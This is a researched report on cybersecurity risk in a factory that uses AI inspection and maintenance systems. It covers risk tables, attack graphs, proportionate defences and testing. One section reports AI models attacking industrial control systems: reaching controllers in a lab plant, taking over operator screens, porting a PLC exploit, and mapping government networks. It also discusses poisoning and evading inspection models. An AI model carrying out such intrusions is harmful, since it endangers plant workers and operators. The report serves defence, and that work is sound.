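Public reports probably undercount attacks on models. A model that someone has tampered with can behave much like one that has gone out of date, so a factory may retrain it without suspecting an attacker. A company that does discover an attack may prefer not to tell its customers. A shortage of public cases therefore doesn't justify entering a likelihood of zero. The experiments on water plants and inspection images don't provide a likelihood either, because they show what an attacker can do with a certain level of access, not how often attackers obtain it.

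### Attackers who use AI

Attacking OT used to require enough specialised knowledge and effort to discourage many hackers, according to *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026). AI is weakening that protection. The consulting firm Booz Allen let leading AI models attack a laboratory replica of a manufacturing plant. The replica had hundreds of IT and OT devices in layered zones, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robot arm. The models met every objective across eight scenarios, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026).

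According to Pogorelec, the models in the test received the address ranges of the networks but no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. Once past the perimeter, one model needed just over 16 minutes to reach the control zone and start acting there. In another test, a model edited the wrong version of an operator screen, saw no change on the displays, then found the right version and took over the control room's screens. The same model found a gateway with open sessions to 14 OT devices, so a single foothold gave access to all of them.

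The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, so System A's edge device is the kind of target they are suited to attack. Some protections held, at least temporarily. One controller initially rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote command to start a motor.

The 16-minute figure should not be used directly in a risk assessment. It comes from a single run and excludes the time needed to breach the perimeter. The laboratory was isolated, and the models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises experience of more than 500 OT security assessments, and the company used the announcement of *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), an earlier study of AI attackers, to promote its own product for countering them. The test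 is good evidence that current models can carry out such an attack, but it doesn't measure how often criminals will try one or how often they will succeed.

*Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a less impressive result. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an attack program from one model of WAGO PLC to another, but the process ended with an unusable PLC. That would suit an attacker who wants to stop the line, since a few hundred dollars is very little compared with a possible ransom. An attacker who wants the press to keep running on false settings would need a different result, because a dead controller attracts attention immediately.

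In May 2026 the security company Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route to OT. According to Pogorelec, the AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find a target and plan an approach, but it did not build any new kind of exploit, and there was no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

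Defenders can use AI as well. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, used a tool called ALOHA to strengthen a simulated water-treatment plant against an attack with more than 100 steps. This took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack typically takes weeks. A factory gains from this speed only if it can fix the weaknesses the tool finds, and a fix for a press may have to wait for the next planned stoppage.

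The evidence suggests that AI mainly reduces the skill and time an attack requires. People who already have a reason to attack a brake-disc factory can therefore try more often, although AI doesn't give anyone a new reason to do so. If serious attempts on the edge device rose from four a year to ten, the chance of a stoppage would rise from 19% to 40%, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. None of these reports measures the actual increase, so the factory should widen the ranges of its estimates instead of multiplying them by a precise factor for AI.

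### The factory's risk table

The simplest way to combine likelihood and damage is to multiply them:

expected yearly loss = yearly likelihood × loss if the attack succeeds

The figures below are invented. They describe the factory as first proposed, with System C connected to the press and no protective measures. The plant manager has since refused that connection, but R1 stays in the table so that the team can see what the refusal achieves. For R1, R2 and R4, the table also gives a range of likelihoods and the resulting losses.

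| Risk | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: an attacker makes System C alter press settings | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.2) | €4m | €200,000 (€40,000 to €800,000) |
| R2: an attacker makes System A pass defective discs | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.05) | €10m | €100,000 (€20,000 to €500,000) |
| R3: a thief copies System A's model | 0.1 | €0.3m | €30,000 |
| R4: an attack on the edge device stops the line | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | €1.5m | €300,000 (€150,000 to €600,000) |
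| R5: a saboteur suppresses System B's alarms | 0.005 | €6m | €30,000 |
| Total | | | €660,000 (€270,000 to €1.96m) |

The losses for R2 and R4 come from the recall and the eight-day stoppage described earlier. For R1, we assume €2.5 million for damage to the press and ten days without production. For R5, we assume €3 million and twenty days, because an unnoticed fault does more damage.

The €660,000 is a long-run average, not a forecast for next year. If the five risks are independent and each happens at most once a year, the chance that none happens in a given year is 67%. In a bad year, the factory could lose €10 million. A small company that could not survive such a loss should insure against it or give R2 more weight than expected loss alone would justify.

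Risks are often linked. An intruder who reaches the gateway with 14 open sessions could stop the line and silence the press alarms in the same week. The average annual loss would still be €660,000, because expected losses add up whether or not the risks are independent, but the losses would fall in fewer and worse years.

One risk can also make another more likely. A thief who has copied System A's model can use it to prepare an attack on the original. Suppose a theft raises the likelihood of R2 from 0.01 to 0.05 for a year. The extra 0.04 multiplied by €10 million is €400,000. With a 10% chance of theft, this adds €40,000 to the expected yearly loss from R3, more than doubling it. The team should add this amount only if its estimate for R2 doesn't already include attacks that start with a stolen model.

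The ranges are wide enough to change the ranking. If R4's likelihood stays at 0.2, R1 ranks above it when R1's likelihood exceeds 0.075, and R2 ranks above it when R2's likelihood exceeds 0.03. But even at the bottom of its range, R4 has an expected loss five times that of R3 or R5. The team can therefore be fairly confident that R4 belongs near the top without knowing its exact likelihood.

### Why injury stays out of the total

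R1 could burst a hose next to a worker. R5 could leave people working beside a failing press because no alarm has sounded. The table includes only the financial losses from both.

If the team put a price on an injury, its low likelihood could mean that it barely changed the total. Suppose sabotage with suppressed alarms has a 20% chance of seriously injuring someone. The yearly likelihood of an injury is then 0.005 × 0.2, or one in 1,000. If the team valued the injury at €2 million, it would add only €2,000 to a total of €660,000. Yet the company might not accept that yearly chance of serious injury from a single machine if it considered the risk separately.

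When a company leaves out a safety device, it saves money while the worker at the press bears the danger. Machinery law also doesn't let a manufacturer offset such a danger against higher output. For each risk, the team should therefore ask whether a successful attack could injure someone despite the light curtain and other safety devices. If so, the risk needs attention whatever its expected loss. The team should ask the same about R2, because a cracked disc could fail on the road.

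### Risk matrices and their errors

Many companies don't multiply anything. They use a risk matrix, a grid that combines bands of likelihood with bands of loss and gives each cell a rating. The brake-disc factory might use this one:

| Yearly likelihood | Loss below €1m | €1m to €5m | Above €5m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.15 | Medium | High (R4) | High |
| 0.02 to 0.15 | Low (R3) | Medium (R1) | High |
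| Below 0.02 | Low | Low | Medium (R2, R5) |

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks. Here R1 and R5 are both rated medium, although the expected loss from R1 is nearly seven times as high. A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. If R3 had a likelihood of 0.14 and a loss of €0.9 million, its expected loss would be €126,000, more than four times that of R5, but it would still be rated lower than R5.

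Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the more damaging risks are the less likely ones. Take a grid with only two bands on each side, divided at a likelihood of 0.5 and a loss of €0.5 million. A risk is low if both values are below the division and medium if one is above it. Now consider only attacks whose likelihood and loss in millions of euros add up to 0.75:

- An attack with a likelihood of 0.65 and a loss of €0.1 million is medium, with an expected loss of €65,000.
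- An attack with a likelihood of 0.4 and a loss of €0.35 million is low, with an expected loss of €140,000.

The same reversal happens with every such pair, so ranking the risks at random would be more accurate. Real risks don't follow this pattern exactly, but factories should take the problem seriously because the most damaging attacks often require the most skill and are therefore rarer.

Matrices are still defensible. The factory's grid takes a few minutes to fill in and puts R4 at the top, as the calculation does. Maintenance and safety staff can discuss whether a risk belongs in a cell without knowing any statistics. A matrix can also rate injuries without giving them a price. Multiplying poor estimates doesn't improve them. Across the range for R1, its rating in the grid would go from low to high, but its expected loss also goes from €40,000 to €800,000.

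Better bands can prevent the worst errors. Suppose each band covers a tenfold range, such as 0.01 to 0.1 or €1 million to €10 million. The team numbers the bands upwards and adds the two numbers for each risk, so each total covers a hundredfold range of expected losses. If one risk scores at least two points more than another, its expected loss is higher, as long as no band is open-ended. If the difference is only one point, the lower-scoring risk may still have the higher expected loss. The factory could use such a grid to sort its long list of risks, and then calculate expected losses for those that might justify a large expense.

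### Attack graphs

An attack graph maps the routes an attacker could take from a weakness to the harm, which a single likelihood doesn't show. It starts with what the attacker might already have, such as a stolen login, and links each step to the new access it provides.

A tool called MulVAL can draw such graphs from a description of each computer's software, services, file permissions and connections. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, point out that this description leaves out what the software is for. Changing a model's training data can affect decisions elsewhere, whereas changing an arbitrary file may affect only one computer. Their extension to MulVAL combines ordinary attacks with attacks on machine learning, so a graph for System A can continue from the labelling computer to the next model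 and on to the discs it passes.

For R2, the graph might have two routes. On one route, an attacker steals the integrator's login (a 5% chance in a given year), reaches the edge device with it (50%) and makes the model less sensitive without anyone noticing in time (20%). On the other, an attacker breaks into the labelling firm (5%), relabels photographs of cracked discs (50%) and produces a model that passes the factory's checks (20%). Each route has a likelihood of 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.005, so their combined likelihood is about 0.01, the figure in the risk table.

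The graph also shows which steps the routes share. If the same stolen login worked on both the edge device and the labelling computer, blocking it would close both routes. But errors in the estimates multiply along a route. If the team's estimate for each of the three steps is twice what it should be, the result for the whole route is eight times what it should be.

Bitton and colleagues list 15 components to protect and 11 kinds of access an attacker might have, from control of the whole training process to the ability to place an object in front of a camera. They based the components on platforms from Uber and Google, which retrain models often and automatically. System A is retrained twice a year, so the factory can leave out several of these components.

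Each type of attack on a model also gets a severity score. Security experts help rank the attacks' attributes through the analytic hierarchy process, which converts pairwise comparisons into weights. For example, if an expert judges one of two attributes three times as important as the other, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The scores make expert opinion more consistent, but they don't measure how often the attacks happen.

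### Ranking attacks on models with FRAME

Few factories employ anyone who specialises in attacks on machine learning. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method for people who know their own system well but don't know how someone could attack its model.

To use FRAME, the system's owner chooses one type of attacker, such as an employee or an outsider, and answers a questionnaire about the model's task and data, the conditions that would help this attacker, and the harm from wrong outputs, stolen data or an overloaded system. FRAME converts the answers about conditions and harm to numbers from 0 to 1. It then uses a ready-made list that links each attack to the conditions it needs and the harm it can do, and looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments. It combines this information with the owner's answers to calculate a risk score for each attack,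 and ranks the attacks by score.

It makes sense to choose the attacker first because success depends so much on access and knowledge, as the liquid-mixing experiment by Pasikhani and colleagues showed. The owner of System A could answer the questionnaire once for an outsider without a login and again for someone with the integrator's stolen login. Altering photographs digitally would be difficult for the outsider and much easier for the person with the login.

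Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real applications, including an email security system and a tool that scores feedback in online shops, and reported that its results agreed closely with experts' analyses. This shows that FRAME can partly replace an expert, but the experts' rankings may not match what attackers do. Attacks may also succeed less often in a factory than the published success rates suggest, because researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work.

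FRAME uses ChatGPT to adapt the questions to a description of the system. A factory should leave sensitive details out of that description, because a summary of its weak points would help an attacker.

FRAME could help the factory decide whether to worry more about doctored photographs or poisoned training data. It would miss R4, the largest risk in the table, if the attacker logged in with the default password and switched off the edge device, because that attack doesn't involve machine learning.

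## Choosing measures in proportion to the risk

If the brake-disc factory does nothing, attacks will cost it an average of €660,000 a year, and it could easily spend more than that on defences. Proportionate protection means putting more effort where an attack is more likely or would do more damage. Spending €100,000 a year to prevent the theft of System A's model makes little sense if the expected loss from theft is €30,000. HSE (2019), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes a similar approach to its own inspections. It considers regulating every system on a site disproportionate, so it concentrates on those that directly affect major hazards or essential services.

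Every system needs a few basic measures, however low its risk score. The factory should change default passwords, install security updates, keep backups, give each person a separate login and close direct connections to the internet. These measures are cheap, and they protect the factory if its risk estimates are wrong. Even low-risk systems need them because an intruder can use a neglected device to reach a more important one.

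Danger to people still needs separate treatment, as it did when the team ranked the risks.

### Three ways to decide

The simplest rule is to adopt a measure if it saves more than it costs:

yearly saving = (likelihood × loss) before the measure − (likelihood × loss) after it

This cost-benefit rule suits stopped lines and recalls, which have a fairly clear price. It is much less suitable for injuries.

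British safety law is stricter and requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An employer may therefore have to adopt a measure that costs more than it saves. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million is grossly disproportionate if it spares five people bruised knees, but not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

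For less obvious cases, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* divides the cost of a measure by its benefit and compares the result with a "disproportion factor", which is higher for greater risks. In its worked example, an explosion at a chemical plant has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 20 people and injure 340. At 2003 values, preventing it over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely in this case, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

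In the earlier estimate, preventing the injury that suppressed alarms (R5) could cause at the press was worth €2,000 a year. Suppose a steel guard around the press's hydraulic hose would prevent it for €5,000 a year. The factory would reject the guard under the cost-benefit rule, but would have to install it under ALARP with a factor of 10, which would require paying up to €20,000 a year to prevent the injury.

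Even a €30,000 guard would be hard to rule out. It would cost only 1.5 times the limit, and HSE warns that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more.

ALARP is a sensible rule for any attack that could injure someone, although it does not bind factories in the EU. HSE treats the cybersecurity of control systems at major-hazard sites as part of plant safety. It also does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as a reason to skip established good practice, unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective.

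The third rule is to set a target security level for each zone, as IEC 62443 does, and meet the requirements for that level. ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024) describes the attackers and counts the requirements for individual components:

| Level | What it protects against | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | 50 |
| 2 | Deliberate attackers with few resources, generic skills and low motivation | 93 |
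| 3 | Attackers with moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control | 116 |
| 4 | Attackers with extensive resources and high motivation | 122 |

ISASecure recommends level 2 as the minimum for off-the-shelf components because level 1 is not designed to stop deliberate attacks. For example, a level 1 component may leave a remote session open indefinitely. ISASecure certifies products, so it has an interest in stricter certification, but its argument is sound for any factory that expects deliberate attacks.

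Target levels are easy to put in a contract, since the buyer doesn't have to estimate losses. But their requirements cover conventional security, so a camera that meets level 2 may still have a model that is easy to fool. The levels also depend on the attacker's skill, and AI models like those in Booz Allen's test may let someone with generic skills do what before only a level 3 attacker could do.

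The factory can combine the three rules by requiring level 2 for new equipment, applying ALARP wherever an attack could injure someone, and using cost-benefit analysis for everything else. Old equipment may never reach level 2. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems* notes that the standards allow compensating measures in that case, such as a firewall in front of an old PLC.

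### Do not give the AI the power

The next six measures work against many kinds of attack, including new ones, because they don't depend on recognising the attack. They are roughly in order of strength.

Without write access to the press controller, System C can't change the pressure directly, whether the attacker used prompt injection, a poisoned model or a stolen login.

The factory can limit access without cutting it off entirely. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US government bodies, recommends separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. System C could then read the oil temperature but not change the pressure setting.

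Limiting an AI's power means giving up whatever it would have achieved with the extra power. For System C, that is about 6 minutes a day compared with using the stored list of settings, or 37 hours a year. A plant whose AI continuously adjusts a kiln to save fuel would lose much more.

System A needs some power because its job is to reject discs, but the factory can limit it to actions that are safe even if they are wrong. System A could be allowed to reject a disc but not to return a rejected one to the line. If the factory ever let System B stop the press, it should not also let System B restart it. An attacker could then waste good discs or cause needless stoppages, which is expensive, but could not start the press while someone was reaching into it.

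This measure fails when the system regains the power without anyone noticing, for example through a forgotten test account or a software update that adds a function.

### Hard limits and independent safety functions

The hard limit of 180 to 210 bar suggested earlier would prevent a dangerous pressure but not a ruined batch. A separate range for each type of disc works better. If the right setting is 190 bar, the PLC could accept only 187 to 193, so an attacker could shift the pressure by at most 3 bar instead of 20. The PLC could also limit how often a setting changes, which would make it harder for an attacker to wear out the valves by constantly adjusting the pressure.

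An attacker who can reprogram the PLC can remove these limits, but a mechanical relief valve that opens at 220 bar has no software to change. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* calls both kinds of measure engineered controls. They act on the physical process or its control logic to prevent or limit damage, whereas ordinary cybersecurity defends the digital systems.

Hard limits are also one way to meet the AI Act's requirement to "control" attacks. In draft EN 18282, CEN-CENELEC defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack.

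Safety functions should not depend on anything the AI can influence. The light curtain should stop the ram through its own safety controller, not through the PLC that receives production settings. CISA recommends separating safety systems from control systems so that an attacker who breaks into one does not also gain access to the other.

Much of the cost is engineering time. Someone has to set and test new limits for every new type of disc, and the factory may have to stop the press to install a separate safety controller. Relief valves can stick, so they need regular tests too.

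Limits often fail because people loosen them. A limit that is too narrow will block legitimate settings, and someone on the night shift may widen it to keep the line running and forget to change it back. CISA recommends that engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review each change to a control system, and that the factory make a full backup immediately before and after the change.

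### Separate networks and send data outwards

Zero trust is the principle that a system should not trust a user or device merely because it is inside the network. Designers who follow it assume that an intruder has already got in and try to limit how far that intruder can go. CISA considers it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office-style zero trust wholesale to operational technology (OT), but separating networks suits factories well because many have done it for decades.

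The factory could put System A's edge device in its own zone. A firewall would let the device receive photographs from the camera, send reject signals to the PLC and send data to a storage computer outside the zone, and would block all other traffic. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance says that wireless devices and temporarily connected devices, such as an integrator's laptop, should also have separate zones.

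The plant should start every data transfer. A computer in the plant sends photographs to the storage computer, and the cloud service collects them from there, so the service never needs a standing connection into the plant. CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfers and checks on the data held in between.

A data diode enforces one-way data flow in hardware. One common design has a light source on the plant side and a light sensor on the other, so no signal can travel back. As a result, the supplier can't repair the edge device remotely through the diode, and the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. New models have to come in another way, often on a USB stick, and CISA warns that removable media are a major attack route into isolated plants. System A gets a new model only twice a year, so the factory has time to check each one on a separate computer. For a model that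 retrains every week, the same procedure would take 26 times as much work.

According to CISA, separation can fail when people bridge the gap between networks, configure virtual networks incorrectly or write firewall rules that allow too much. A technician might bridge the gap by plugging in a mobile router to download a manual and leaving it there. A firewall also won't stop false readings that arrive over a permitted connection, and a diode doesn't protect secrets in the data that the plant sends out.

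Each zone should be able to run without the others. If System A can keep inspecting discs when the cloud connection is down, the factory can disconnect from the cloud during an attack without stopping the line.

Security updates need similar compromises. CISA advises more frequent updates for firewalls and remote-access systems than for most OT, because they protect everything behind them. Until press controllers can be updated at a planned stoppage, the factory can isolate them further or block traffic that matches a known attack. Ideally, the factory would test updates on a duplicate system. If that is too expensive, it should ask what the supplier has tested.

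Encryption can also delay time-critical messages, and an expired certificate may stop them altogether. CISA therefore prioritizes digital signatures inside the plant. If the messages are unencrypted, an expired certificate doesn't have to stop production. CISA still recommends encryption for data that enters or leaves the control network.

### Restrict accounts

Network separation doesn't help much if an intruder has a login that works across the boundary. The factory should give each account only the permissions it needs and send all remote logins through a well-protected computer called a jump host. The jump host can require a second proof of identity even if the old PLC behind it supports only a shared password.

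The press maker doesn't need permanent access. A connection that is always open gives an attacker 8,760 hours a year to use a stolen login. If the factory opens it only for six four-hour maintenance sessions a year, the attacker has 24 hours. The risk falls by a smaller proportion than the hours do, because an attacker can wait for a session or phone the shift manager and ask for one.

CISA also advises against connecting the login systems of the office and the plant. If they are connected, an attacker who steals an office administrator's login may be able to create an account on the press network. Separate login systems take more work to maintain, and someone has to remove departing employees from both.

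Account restrictions can be dangerous in an emergency. A technician who needs to shut down a failing press can't wait for a code to arrive by phone. CISA therefore considers emergency access essential and suggests special accounts that work for a limited time and leave a detailed log. Temporary access for routine work must also be quick to obtain, or staff will find workarounds, such as a shared password on a note beside the screen, which can leave the factory less secure than before.

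### Human approval

Approval works best for infrequent decisions that a person has time to check. A technician could approve the six daily changes to the press settings, but nobody could check every decision by System A, which inspects a disc every 8.6 seconds. When a system only gives advice, CISA and its partners suggest sending that advice through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

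The main weakness of relying on a technician's approval is that it can become automatic. After approving hundreds of correct drafts, a technician starts to see careful checking as a waste of time. CISA and its partners warn that reliance on AI can reduce oversight and erode manual skills, but they don't measure how quickly this happens.

The effect could be large. Suppose three false work orders reach System C's technicians in a year, and a proper check always catches a false order. If the technicians properly check nine out of ten orders, the chance that at least one false order gets through is 27% (1 − 0.9³). If they properly check only one in five, the chance is 99%.

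The factory can make careless approval harder. For the five or so daily orders that involve safety devices, pressures or electrical isolation, the technician could look up the critical value in the press manual and type it in. The software would accept the order only if that value matched the one in the draft. At one minute per order, the check would take about 30 hours a year. An attacker would then have to falsify both the draft and the manual, or hope that the technician copied the value from the draft.

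An attacker who controls the approval computer can also show the technician 190 bar while sending 209 bar to the PLC. For changes to a machine, the technician should therefore confirm the setting on the machine's own panel, which shows the value the PLC received.

Approval takes staff time and delays the work. It also makes the approver responsible for the result, so they need the authority to refuse, even when production is behind schedule.

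### A fallback that does not need the AI

A fallback doesn't prevent an attack, but it reduces the loss and makes it easier to switch off a system that staff no longer trust. CISA and its partners recommend falling back to conventional automation or manual work, with thresholds that define when to switch.

For System B, the fallback could be fixed alarm limits in the PLC and regular checks by a technician. For System C, it could be printed manuals and blank work orders.

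System A is harder to replace. If a person needs 20 seconds to inspect a disc, checking half the normal output of 10,000 a day would take 28 hours of work, or three to four full-time people. They would also need good lighting, gauges and enough practice to recognise a crack.

A fallback can fail because it depends on the same thing as the AI. If the printed manuals are out of date and the current ones are on the server that an attacker has locked, System C's fallback is useless. People also lose skills they rarely use, so the factory has to rehearse the fallback. An attacker may want to force a switch to manual work if the staff doing it are easier to deceive than the AI.

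### What the factory should buy

The factory considers four measures. The last column shows how the savings change over the ranges of likelihood in the risk table.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Effect | Yearly saving | Range of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove System C's write access and add hard limits | €20,000 | Cuts R1 by 90% | €180,000 | €36,000 to €720,000 |
| Separate and patch System A's edge device | €60,000 | Cuts R4 by 75% | €225,000 | €112,500 to €450,000 |
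| Check a sample of discs with an independent gauge | €40,000 | Cuts the loss from R2 from €10m to €2m | €80,000 | €16,000 to €400,000 |
| Adversarial training for System A | €50,000 | Cuts the likelihood of R2 from 0.01 to 0.007 | €30,000 alone; €6,000 after gauging | €6,000 to €150,000 alone; €1,200 to €30,000 after gauging |

The first three measures cost €120,000 a year and save €485,000, which reduces the expected loss from €660,000 to €175,000.

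Removing System C's write access and separating the edge device are worth the money anywhere in the likelihood ranges. This would hold even if their effects were considerably overestimated. At the lowest likelihoods, removing the write access would break even if it cut R1 by only 50%, and separating the edge device would break even if it cut R4 by only 40%.

Gauging reduces the loss by finding the problem sooner. Each day, a technician uses an eddy-current probe to check 60 discs that System A has passed. If an attacker makes System A pass every defective disc, about 1% of the discs it passes will be defective, and 300 checks over five days have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). System A normally misses about three defective discs a day, so finding one doesn't prove an attack, and staff should then check several hundred more. If they stop the problem after five and a half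 days, the factory has to recall 55,000 discs instead of 500,000. At €18 a disc plus €1 million for the investigation, the total cost is about €2 million.

The daily sample works poorly against a narrower attack. If System A misses only cracks near a bolt hole, which make up 3% of all cracks, the sample would take an average of 56 days to include one of them.

Whether gauging saves more than it costs depends on the likelihood of R2. Gauging saves €8 million per attack, so it breaks even at a yearly likelihood of 0.005, which is within the estimated range of 0.002 to 0.05. Its savings also overlap with those from separating the edge device. In the attack graph for R2, half of the likelihood came from attackers using a stolen login to reach that device. If separation blocks three quarters of those attacks, R2's yearly likelihood falls to 0.00625 and gauging saves only €50,000 a year.

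A better reason to buy gauging is that it would reduce the number of defective discs leaving the factory in a successful attack from about 5,000 to 550, and any defective disc could fail on the road. Gauging would also make a €10 million loss much less likely, which matters to a company that could not survive one.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, is poor value here. On its own, it saves less than it costs at the central estimate. With gauging in place, each attack costs only €2 million, so preventing some of them saves even less, and the training doesn't pay for itself anywhere in the likelihood range. It would make more sense for a factory that couldn't check its products independently.

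Of the remaining €175,000, R4 accounts for €75,000, R3 and R5 for €30,000 each, and R1 and R2 for €20,000 each. Hand inspection is a good candidate for the next measure. It would cut the cost of an eight-day stoppage by about €520,000 if the attack disabled System A but left the rest of the line working, and if staff could inspect half the normal output from the second day. At R4's current likelihood of 0.05, that saving is worth about €26,000 a year, so the factory should prepare for hand inspection if training and equipment cost less than that.

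R5 could still injure someone, so the factory should install the €5,000 hose guard even though the guard would not pay for itself.

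## Testing whether the defences hold

The brake-disc factory chose its defences based on their assumed effects. For example, it assumed that separating and patching System A's edge device would prevent 75% of the attacks that stop the line. A test can show whether and where the separation fails, but it can't confirm the 75% figure, because nobody knows which attacks criminals will try.

### What to decide before the test

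A test plan starts with a claim that a test could disprove. "System A is robust" is too vague. A better claim is that someone who spends ten minutes beside the line, without a login, can't make System A pass more than 10% of defective discs. (It normally passes 3%.)

The plan then describes what the attacker knows and can reach. Ozbek and colleagues did this well in their study of contaminated training data. Their attacker knew which readings the detector used and roughly how engineers trained it, but couldn't touch the test data or the running detector. They say that their attacks fell short of the worst case.

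The testers must also keep within the attacker's physical limits. For the claim about System A, they may move a lamp or smear the lens, but not edit image files. They should repeat each attack under varied conditions; *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing flaws and sensor noise. If the factory camera is fixed, they should spend most of their time on lighting and dirt.

Overall accuracy can understate the harm an attack does. Suppose an attack lowers System A's accuracy from 99.5% to 99.1%, which means 40 more mistakes in 10,000 discs. If all 40 are missed defects, System A passes 43 of the day's 100 defective discs instead of 3. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that missed defects cost significantly more in production than false rejects. It uses an industry measure that fixes the share of defective parts missed and then counts how many good parts the model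 still gets right.

A successful command to a machine may do no harm. In *PLCBench*, AI agents attacked real PLCs that controlled simulated processes. An agent changed a value that the process used in 137 of 240 runs, but kept the process in the harmful state it was aiming for in only 75. Counting every such change as a success would have nearly doubled the agents' success rate. The researchers judged each run from separate records of the network, the PLC and the process, and ignored the agents' accounts. The factory should likewise measure the press's pressure with a gauge that the testers can't falsify.

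The plant manager should set the pass mark before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the system achieved. The test plan also needs a rule for when to stop, or the testers may stop when they run out of ideas or budget and report that as a pass. KIOS, a research centre at the University of Cyprus, mentions such a rule in an overview of AI standards.

### Five types of test

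Clause 11 of draft EN 18282 has separate parts for five types of test. CEN-CENELEC also gives attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria their own parts. The brake-disc factory could apply the five types like this:

| Type | Test | Harm to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Retrain a copy of System B on pressures that creep up by 4 bar a week | Seal leaks that no longer cause an alarm | It still detects every recorded leak that the old version detected |
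| Adversarial | Change the scene around System A's camera | Defective discs that stay on the conveyor | At most 10% |
| Confidentiality | Try to copy System A from traffic on the line's network | Deceptions that work on the copy and then on the original | None within 30 days |
| Model exploitation | Look for images that crash System A or that it already misjudges | Defective discs that pass because of the fault | The PLC rejects any disc without a valid result |
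| Composite and red-team | Start with the integrator's login and try to install an altered model on a duplicate edge device | An altered model that could decide which discs to reject | The device refuses the model, and staff receive an alert within an hour |

The factory still needs ordinary security tests, such as trying the default password, but they aren't enough. As Thermos points out, a system can satisfy important cybersecurity controls and still give misleading recommendations.

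Adversarial tests should include attacks of several strengths. Khan and Krawczyk tested their inspection defence with changes of up to 2, 8 and 16 brightness steps out of 255, and its performance declined smoothly. They take this as a sign of robustness, because a defence that merely hides the information an attack needs often fails suddenly as attacks get stronger.

Tests should also include a variety of attacks. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (2025) tests a detector separately on attacks like those in its training and on new ones, since it may only have memorised the old ones. Software can generate many more new attacks than people can design by hand. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) contrasts 36 handmade attacks in earlier work with 117,960 that software generated from patterns. The larger number is useful only if the attacks differ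 in ways that affect detection.

In a red-team test, people play the attacker and combine whatever methods work. Staves, Gouglidis and colleagues note in *Risk Based Scoping of Adversary Centric Security Testing* that these tests also train the staff who respond to incidents. This is a good reason not to tell everyone in advance, although the shift manager and the safety staff must know.

Hard limits are much easier to test than AI models. If the PLC should accept only 187 to 193 bar, testers send 186 and 194 and check that it refuses both. They then try to change the limit with every account that can reach the PLC. Engineers can also read the PLC's logic, so they don't have to rely on a sample of test inputs.

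### From simulation to the running line

CISA and its partners recommend progressing from test equipment to production. Testing can start with a simulated controller, which is enough when physical effects don't matter, such as when testers check who can log in. The agencies also warn against exposing production data in test environments. A competitor could easily steal real press settings from a poorly protected test computer.

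The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a real controller runs a simulated machine. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes such a setup for a nuclear plant. Real PLCs take over selected functions, such as controlling the water level in a steam generator, while a simulator calculates how the rest of the plant behaves. The brake-disc factory could connect a spare press PLC to a computer that calculates oil pressure. Testers could then raise the simulated pressure to 300 bar without bursting a hose, while still working with the real PLC's protocols and faults. But the simulation might not include a sticking valve or a worn seal, so passing this test doesn't prove that the press is safe.

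These tests also run at the speed of the process. The 240 runs in *PLCBench* took 118 hours of PLC time, or about half an hour each. At that rate, 300 runs on a single PLC would take more than six days of continuous testing.

The factory should test on the real line only after that, and under supervision. For System A, testers could send defective discs with known serial numbers past the camera during a planned stoppage. Technicians at the end of the conveyor would collect and count every disc so that none reached a customer.

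### How a test can cause an accident

Testers often begin with a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to see which devices answer. In *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, Duggan (2005) describes a ping sweep during which a nine-foot robot arm on standby swung about 180 degrees. The person in the room was out of its reach. Another sweep froze a system in a chip factory and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. In a third case, consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into its control system and locked it up, so the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

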